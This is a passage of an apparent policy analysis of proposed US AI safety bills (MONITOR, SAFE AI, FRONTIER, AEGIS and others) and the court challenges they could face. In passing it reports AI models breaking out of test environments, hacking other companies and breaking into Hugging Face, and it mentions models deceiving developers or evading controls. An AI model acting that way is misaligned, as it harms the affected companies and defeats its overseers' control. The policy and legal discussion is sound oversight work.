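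| FRONTIER Act, July version (Obernolte, Trahan) | None, apart from registration; stop orders instead | 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Audits, assessors' reports and incident reports | The Secretary of Commerce, for stop orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Lawful unless stopped | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | None; a power to block dangerous models | — | Evaluation by independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department | No binding federal safety standard | Lawful unless blocked | — |
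| AEGIS Act, Anthropic's draft | None; stop orders instead | — | Periodic evaluation by registered assessors | A federal judge | Imminent risk to more than 50 people, or of $1 billion in damage | Lawful unless a judge agrees to a stop | — |

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (press release, republished by Targeted News Service). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it a "full-on licensing regime" under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

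Schiff gave his reasons at a conference in October, arguing that too much profit was at stake for voluntary safeguards to last, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that slows down for safety falls behind its rivals, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. This is a good argument for a common rule, although it doesn't settle whether that rule should be a licence.

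The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey with a rival bill, says these organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A licensing system also favours companies that can afford the paperwork. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns of "regulatory moats" and of assessors who come to serve the industry (cited in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The added barrier to entry may matter less at the frontier, where training already costs more than most companies can raise.

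The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, would permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and had written rules. In *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, a November newspaper column, the environmental campaigner Kyler (2026) lists the plan among the proposals before Congress and writes that violations would carry severe penalties.

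According to the sponsors' summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the ban covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first part of this definition is hard to apply because AI doesn't improve evenly across human abilities. A model that outdid professional mathematicians but couldn't manage a small shop would be a difficult case. The second part describes the danger better, but a developer could hardly test for it safely.

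Most laws that require approval make a company wait while officials examine its evidence, but this pause would end only when the department was ready, however good a developer's results were. A president who wanted AI development to resume would therefore have a reason to staff the department quickly and write minimal rules, and anyone able to block appointments could prolong the pause.

The wait for an AI department's rules could be long. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after Congress passed its founding law in November 2002, but those agencies already had staff. An AI department would have to hire from a small pool of experts before it could start writing rules.

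Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling any pause of this kind "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the technology has great benefits. Casar replied that people must ban AI too powerful for them to control. Amodei's point about rival states is stronger against a long national pause than a short one, and the bill sets no limit on the pause's length. His point is weaker against a ban on systems that nobody could control, since a government that built one would also be in danger.

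### Government testers with the power to block

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill stronger than the other two main bills, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act.

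*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy said developers should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text, so details may change.

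Embedded evaluators would make internal use much easier to observe, because someone who works in the developer's offices and has access to its systems could see that use begin. Government staff can also hold security clearances, and the developer doesn't pay them. But they would work alongside the people they were checking, perhaps for years, and some would hope for a job with the developer.

The draft meets the main demands that more than a dozen advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), made in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. The groups wanted binding government standards, more examination of models before internal or external deployment, and freedom for states to go further.

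The draft combines a duty to meet standards with a power to block release, but it leaves open what happens if the evaluators are late. The final text should either make release wait for the evaluators' report or set a deadline and accept the risk that comes with it.

The most unusual provision, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. The most obvious input to limit is computing power. CAISI could also require companies to keep specified levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

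Suppose a developer's last model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and its bound allows fourfold growth a year. It may use up to 1.2 × 10^27 operations for next year's model and 4.8 × 10^27 the year after, without waiting for anyone to evaluate the earlier models. CAISI could require such a wait by keeping the bound fixed until it has accepted the last model's results, which would be close to the moving cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. The draft is somewhat unclear about who would choose the bound. If the company sets its own and CAISI only enforces it, the company has a strong incentive to set it high.

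The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most of its other measures after 18 months.

### Review against a clock

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. The developer would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, and could take another 30 days if needed.

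The developer generally has to implement the agency's recommendations before deployment, but may deploy without them if the agency doesn't finish in time. The bill is therefore less strict than the MONITOR Act, which bars a release if the government hasn't responded, and stricter than OpenAI's blueprint, under which CAISI's recommendations wouldn't be binding even if they came on time.

Gottheimer wants a compulsory review because he thinks that officials should examine powerful models before anyone deploys them, and that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. The review deadline addresses the fear that an agency might delay an application for years, but it also makes the amount of oversight depend on how many reviews the agency can complete before it.

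Suppose five developers each submit one new model and three substantial modifications a year. At 30 days each, those 20 reviews would take 600 days of a team's time, so the NSA would need two teams. Two teams could manage if submissions were evenly spaced, but rivals often launch models close together. If all five developers submitted a model on the same day, the teams could finish only four reviews in 60 days, and the fifth developer could release its model without a review.

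A developer that expected a bad result might even submit its model in a busy month. The law could reduce this problem by letting the agency pause its review deadline when submissions exceed a stated number, or by requiring it to review the models with the largest gains in capability first.

The review also leaves out some important risks. It concerns weapons and cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't necessarily examine whether a model deceives its developer or tries to escape its controls. Because it applies only before deployment, it would come too late to prevent harm during internal use, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

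OpenAI's June blueprint relies more on what happens after release. Khan notes that liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for companies that follow the rules, would give the blueprint's other duties consequences. But the blueprint states this liability only as a single principle. A workable version would have to settle, among other things, how a victim proves that a particular model caused the harm. Until such details are settled, a developer that ignored CAISI's advice would risk a lawsuit without knowing the terms of its liability.

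### Participation as the price of release

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed an earlier and simpler rule in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Any developer whose system crossed a compute threshold would have to take part before putting it on the market. The bill sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and the penalty at $1 million or more per day of violation.

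A developer would have to provide materials such as its code, training data and model weights on request. Releasing a model without complying would be illegal. But the bill doesn't make release depend on a good result, so a developer that complied could lawfully release a model that failed every test.

The programme had no pass mark because it was partly a way to gather evidence. The department would have to use its findings to recommend a permanent system of regulation to Congress. The senators' approach makes sense if officials don't yet know enough to set a pass mark. It also gives developers less reason to hide weaknesses, since a bad result wouldn't block a launch. But the public would get little protection while the government learned.

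The Energy Department is a reasonable choice for this work because its national laboratories have supercomputers, classified facilities and staff who understand nuclear weapons. However, most later proposals put evaluation in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements.

### Stop orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject.

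Section 4(k) is the only part of the July version that stops a large developer from acting until it meets a condition. The developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. As in New York, the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing one is up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years to count as a large developer.

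The government's main power is in section 8, which authorises emergency orders. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an independent verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this.

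If a 90-day final order immediately follows a 45-day provisional one, the restriction lasts at most 135 days before the Secretary must make a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions. The developer can demand a quick hearing and then go to the federal district court in Washington. A developer that defied a provisional order for all 45 days could face $450 million in fines for a single violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

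These penalties are far heavier than those in the state laws. The procedure would also address several complaints about the government's improvised actions in June. The developer would know why officials had restricted its model and what it had to do next, and Congress would receive a copy of every order.

But section 8 would also limit federal officials' power, since they could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under that section. If officials again wanted to use export controls, as they did against Anthropic's models, but their real reason was an imminent catastrophe, they would have to use section 8 instead. They could still argue that they were acting for another reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign governments, and a court would have to decide whether that was true.

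Most dangers wouldn't qualify for an emergency order, and for those the bill relies on the assessors that very large developers must retain. The House text requires the assessors to report at least every six months to the developer and the new Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time, so the company can't withhold a bad report or edit it first. But the bill doesn't require the company to delay its next model until the report is finished or any recommended corrections are made.

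To deter lenient assessments, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The assessor can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives assessors a reason to report problems. In Gujarat, repeat tests exposed lenient auditors within weeks, but an AI assessor might give favourable reports for years before a failure exposed it. The threat of revocation may also encourage assessors to list every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports less useful.

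Broadband Breakfast quotes Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The July bill provides some tools, including fines, injunctions and emergency orders. But it provides no way to hold back a model if its assessor has found a serious weakness and no imminent catastrophe.

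The most prominent objection to the July bill was to section 9, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning frontier transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the parent draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

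In her revised version, released by early December, Trahan concedes this point and would leave stronger state laws in force. She was still talking to Obernolte, who hadn't formally joined the new bill. The bill keeps a new regulator, private assessors and a power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would therefore have little guidance on how safe a model must be to avoid a blocking order.

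### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

On 16 October Politico published details of the AEGIS Act, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

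Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. These provisions resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but under this bill the government would also need a federal judge to approve a stop.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can restrict a model without first going to court, and the restriction applies while the developer contests it. If the government has to persuade a judge first, the model stays in use until the judge agrees. Judges can grant temporary orders quickly in an emergency, but officials would have very little time to explain a technical danger convincingly.

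Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Hashim's criticism seems mostly right, since officials restricted two of Anthropic's own models in June without going to a judge. Involving a judge has some merit, because an independent court would guard against the political favouritism that worries the Center for American Progress. But the FRONTIER Act offers much of the same protection through review after the order, without leaving the model available in the meantime.

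Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a broader outline. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes five rules. Companies would assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed assessors would carry out compulsory tests. Evaluators would have the same access as employees. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model with heightened capabilities to improve future ones. The law would also allow training or deployment to be blocked when capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

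Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, whereas in his outline Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

Anthropic has adopted parts of the outline voluntarily. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days before a new model works on its successors. Since Anthropic thinks 60 to 90 days is right for everyone, one could expect it to start closer to that, although it would be waiting while its rivals did not. Schiff described this collective problem, which is a good reason to set the length of the wait by statute.

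Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down their most advanced systems. According to Kyler, the Department of Homeland Security could order a temporary slowdown or a termination. Lieu's office cited the hack by OpenAI's models and argued that the government needs clear authority to shut down AI that goes rogue. The bill would usefully complement the others, but it too would let a model run until someone notices a danger.

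### Which proposals depend on an earlier system

None of the bills plainly forbids a larger training run before someone has analysed the previous model. The MONITOR Act, the American AI Security Act, OpenAI's blueprint and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill all concern the model a developer is about to release, so their requirements would apply only after the developer had trained it.

The Sanders-Casar pause holds back development until the government sets rules, and no evaluation of an existing model would count towards ending it. The new department could later write rules that require an evaluation of each step before the next, but the bill, as its sponsors describe it, leaves that choice to the department.

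The FRONTIER Act would create a weaker link between evaluations of earlier models and limits on new ones. Its six-monthly assessments would record how a company's earlier models had behaved and whether the company had fixed their faults. A Secretary could use that record to justify an emergency order against a new model. But the Act wouldn't require a developer to wait for the next assessment before starting a training run, even one ten times larger than its last.

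The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making larger training runs wait for evaluation of earlier systems. CAISI might be able to make growth in training compute depend on acceptance of the previous model's results. The government's tests before internal use could also slow development of the next model, because developers increasingly use their current models to build new ones, and a model that failed the tests couldn't lawfully do that work. The developer could still train a successor using its human staff and older models.

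Amodei's waiting period also applies to the link between one model generation and the next. As reported, it requires only a delay, so a developer could wait 90 days and proceed without learning anything about the model. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to test the model during the wait and an official to accept the results before the model begins work on its successor. His fifth rule is closer to a full scale-up gate because it compares capabilities with safeguards and allows training itself to be blocked. But it is an outline, and someone would have to decide how to measure whether safeguards had kept pace with capabilities.

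The MONITOR Act would be easy to adapt because it already has an approval stage to which Congress could add a condition. A licensing authority could first approve a release to a few hundred named users, then require an analysis of that trial before approving general release. The FRONTIER Act would need a larger change because it makes the developer's next step lawful by default.

### The new Congress

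Every bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, said in October that he hadn't ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority.

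Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its drafters had filed it whole. They split it into 11 bills, and the House Science Committee approved those assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce. Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, but by then Trahan had rewritten it without him as a formal sponsor.

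Maria Cantwell, who led the Senate Commerce Committee until 2025, could chair it again. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her October plan. A federal agency would develop safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before releasing covered models. If developers could not release a model until it passed an audit, that rule would be stronger than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

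President Trump remains the main obstacle to such a bill. He has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and prefers voluntary commitments. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill. With the same Democratic support, the bill would normally need four Republicans to get the 60 Senate votes required to reach him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

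Public opinion may help these bills. The law firm cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Several of the bills already have a Republican sponsor, including the SAFE AI Act, the American AI Security Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But the MONITOR Act has the clearest requirement for approval before release, and Hashim and colleagues count the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill among the three leading proposals.

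The provisions most likely to pass are those that would not delay training or deployment. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing already had the support of large developers and safety advocates, and could move quickly. A law limited to those measures would give the federal government much of the information that California and New York will soon collect, but a developer could still begin its next training run before anyone in government had read that information.

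## Challenges in court

A developer delayed for months by a scale-up gate has good reason to sue, so the stricter bills before Congress would probably face lawsuits soon after becoming law. The developer could argue that the gate restricts speech, that the agency lacks the authority to run it, that a state is interfering with interstate commerce, or that officials acted unfairly. The speech claim is the least settled. It is also the greatest threat to a gate, because a court that accepted it could reverse the default that developers must wait for evaluation.

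### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, or whether a language model's output is.

The best-known lower-court case began in the 1990s, when the State Department refused Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority gave First Amendment protection to source code, the text that programmers write and read, comparing it to a mathematician's equations. It did not extend this protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment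 Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, notes that the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

Rozenshtein argues that a model's weights are closer to object code because they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and their main use is to make a machine do something. Researchers can learn from studying weights, but he argues that this is true of any object. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that this does not make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher agree about weights but expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss.

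A recent case about gun files gives this view some support. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make an untraceable pistol, and New Jersey made it a crime to send them to unlicensed residents. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files expressed, so the courts never decided whether the New Jersey law was an unlawful restraint.

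The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is protected automatically or only when it shows further signs of expression. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The Third Circuit's decision does not bind courts in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, but a Supreme Court ruling would.

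A model's outputs have a better claim to protection than its weights. In a May 2025 ruling, a judge said only that she was not prepared to call a chatbot's output speech at that early stage of the case. JD Supra's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* somewhat overstates the ruling by describing it as the first to hold that AI output is not protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as the speech of the people who use the model. Readers have rights too, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post, although its foreign authors had no such right of their own.

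### The *Freedman* safeguards

Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model could count as one if a court treats the model as speech. The main precedent, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a state board that had to approve every film before a cinema could show it. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it to the board, and Maryland conceded that the board would have approved it.

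The Supreme Court struck the scheme down because the board had no deadline and the cinema owner had to start any court case himself. In the only reported appeal, the first court ruling had taken four months and the final one six. The Court set three conditions for such schemes:

- The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
- Any restraint before a judge rules must last only for a short, fixed period.
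- The judge must decide promptly.

A law modelled on drug approval would fail all three of *Freedman*'s requirements. The developer has to prove safety, the training run or deployment stays barred while officials deliberate, and a refused developer must bring the lawsuit. If *Freedman* applied, an agency with doubts about a model would have to sue by a deadline and persuade a judge. With evidence as unclear as METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the agency might well lose. The law would then work much like a waiting period during which the agency could seek an order to stop the developer.

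Of the current bills, the MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable to a court challenge, since it keeps a model off the market until the regulator responds. The American AI Security Act has a deadline, but a developer that objected to the NSA's recommendations would apparently have to sue. Anthropic's AEGIS draft, which critics call weak, comes closest to the *Freedman* procedure because the government must convince a judge before stopping a model.

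The government's best reply is that officials would be judging a model's capabilities rather than the content of its output. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the *Freedman* safeguards did not apply to permits for large events in parks, because officials were not judging the content of anyone's speech. The permit scheme still needed clear standards and access to a court. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network fits this precedent fairly well.

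Other tests fit it less well, such as testing whether a model will write instructions for making a pathogen, because they evaluate text. Required safety training could also change what a model says on unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code led them to give malicious responses in other conversations too.

If a court decides that a gate targets content, it applies strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the gate is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think a court could accept the risk of biological weapons on similar grounds, but might find loss of control too abstract.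 They were writing in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The government would now have more concrete evidence.

A law that makes AI training or deployment wait for evaluation faces only intermediate scrutiny if it is content-neutral, meaning it must be substantially related to an important government interest. Courts have often upheld software rules under this test or because they did not consider the software speech. For example, the Second Circuit let the federal futures regulator require registration from sellers of a program that told customers when to trade.

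Courts also disagree about when a licensing law regulates speech. Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS to review drone owner's NC licensing dispute* describes how North Carolina stopped a drone operator from doing work that amounted to surveying without a licence. The Fourth Circuit sided with the state, and the operator's lawyers say the list of factors it used conflicts with the approach of several other appeals courts. The result of a challenge to an AI gate might therefore depend partly on where the developer sues.

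Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably allow approval regulation that follows the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a version of the same analysis, Mark (2025) calls the analysis a starting point for future work. The conclusion is reasonable, but an approval requirement that follows those safeguards would be much less strict.

### Training, weights and access

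| What the gate holds back | Developer's best speech argument | Government's best reply | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Training is a step in producing speech | The trigger is computing power, whatever the model will say | Lowest |
| Publication of the weights | Publishing a file is publication, and researchers study weights | Almost nobody can read them, and they work as instructions | Moderate |
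| Public access through an interface | Users have a right to receive the answers | The tests concern dangerous abilities, and other models remain available | Highest |

Limits on training carry some legal risk, because restricting the inputs to speech can violate the First Amendment. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, while a compute threshold applies regardless of a model's message.

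The waiting requirement least open to a free-speech challenge also has the weakest evidence behind it, so officials would struggle to prove danger if a court demanded proof. A requirement to wait before releasing a model through an interface would have much better evidence, but it faces the strongest speech claim and delays the kind of release that is easiest to reverse.

A law that barred researchers from publishing papers would be legally riskier than any of these. Since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government has had to show that a publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" in order to block it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

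### Whether the agency has the power

An agency needs statutory authority to delay AI training or deployment, even if the delay does not restrict speech. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have pushed power companies away from coal. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency's interpretation.

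These rulings make it risky to rely on older laws to delay AI training or deployment. Mark and Scher examine the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in a 2023 order to support reporting rules for AI developers. The Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, so it is a poor basis for stopping a company from releasing a system. Its ban on hoarding scarce materials does not suit model weights either, because anyone who has them can copy them. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before his successor revoked it, so its legality remains untested.

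Export controls are a somewhat better basis because they already restrict transfers of software. But Bullock calls the authorities behind the June action against Anthropic's Fable model potentially questionable, and notes that they were not designed for frontier AI. A company would also find them hard to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials plainly exceeded their powers. The government can therefore sometimes get a company to comply for a few weeks on weak authority, but a permanent requirement to wait for evaluation would give many companies time to find a claim that succeeds.

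*Loper Bright* also affects new statutes with vague terms. If CAISI used the growth bounds in the draft SAFE AI Act to make a developer wait for evaluation, the developer could argue that Congress had never authorised such a requirement, and a judge would decide without deferring to CAISI. One clear sentence in the bill would settle the point. Under the ruling, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to set a threshold or define a term.

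The agency must then use that power reasonably. Courts strike down rules and decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", such as those that ignore an important part of the problem or contradict the agency's own evidence. They usually defer more to an agency's technical findings than to its legal conclusions. A certifier that publishes its tests, error rates and reasons should be able to defend a refusal even when experts disagree. One that relies on an unpublished standard, as federal officials did with GPT-5.6, would have much more trouble.

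### Gates set by the states

A state law of this kind faces a further problem because its effects would reach far beyond the state. Congress can override state law by statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. The Trump administration has therefore gone to court. A Justice Department memorandum created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

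That claim rests on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits state laws even when Congress has not acted. It bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses. Under the "Pike" test, a neutral law also fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs.

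By the same reasoning, California could probably bar the release of an unevaluated model to Californians, wherever the developer had trained it. A law that barred a Texas company from training a model in Texas would be much harder to defend. Challengers would argue that even the restriction on release was too burdensome, because a developer that couldn't reliably identify its Californian users might have to delay the model everywhere.

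Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems became the main test case in 2026. xAI sued on 9 April, before the law took effect. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) lists the company's four claims, which concern free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. xAI argued that the law would force it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's views. It also objected that the law covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks after xAI sued, with its own equal protection claim.

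Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* indicates that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction. If a law requiring developers to wait for evaluations were suspended in this way, it would protect nobody while the case continued, and the case could last longer than a model generation. The speech claim in Colorado is stronger than most claims against such a law would be, because the fairness of a model's answers is closer to a matter of opinion than its skill at hacking is.

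xAI did worse in Minnesota, where it challenged a ban on tools that generate fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because of that delay and because xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. A developer that sued promptly over a real restriction on speech would have a better chance, since courts usually treat the loss of free speech as irreparable.

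### Fair procedure and trade secrets

The Constitution also requires due process before the government takes away someone's property. Mark and Scher think a developer has little claim to a licence it has never held, but a stronger claim to keep one it already has. The government would normally have to offer a hearing before revoking a licence. In an emergency, officials can act before a hearing, as when they seize spoiled food. Licences that expire limit how long a developer can claim a right to keep them.

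A valid law does not protect officials who use it to punish a critic. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued in a court brief that the Pentagon violated the First Amendment by acting against Anthropic for refusing to cooperate. A developer that is denied approval could make the same claim, so the certifier should document why it treated similar models differently.

Trade secrets are mainly a legal problem for these laws if the government publishes them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's secret data was property, but that a company had no claim to compensation for data it submitted knowing the government might disclose it. A law that gates training or deployment should therefore state its disclosure terms in advance. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires summaries of training data, claiming that the state was taking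 its trade secrets. Forced publication can also raise free speech claims, as a Lawfare article on California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act explains. Confidential filing with a certifier reduces both risks.

### The same dispute in an EU court

In the EU, a developer would argue that the waiting requirement breached its freedom to conduct a business, and perhaps its freedom of expression. Judges would then ask whether the requirement was proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim, no stricter than necessary, and not too burdensome for what it achieved. When legislators have made a complex technical choice, judges usually intervene only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate.

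The precautionary principle also helps the regulator by allowing it to act before scientists have settled how large a risk is. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on using an antibiotic in animal feed, although nobody had proved that this use spread resistance to people. But the court held that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough and that officials needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed.

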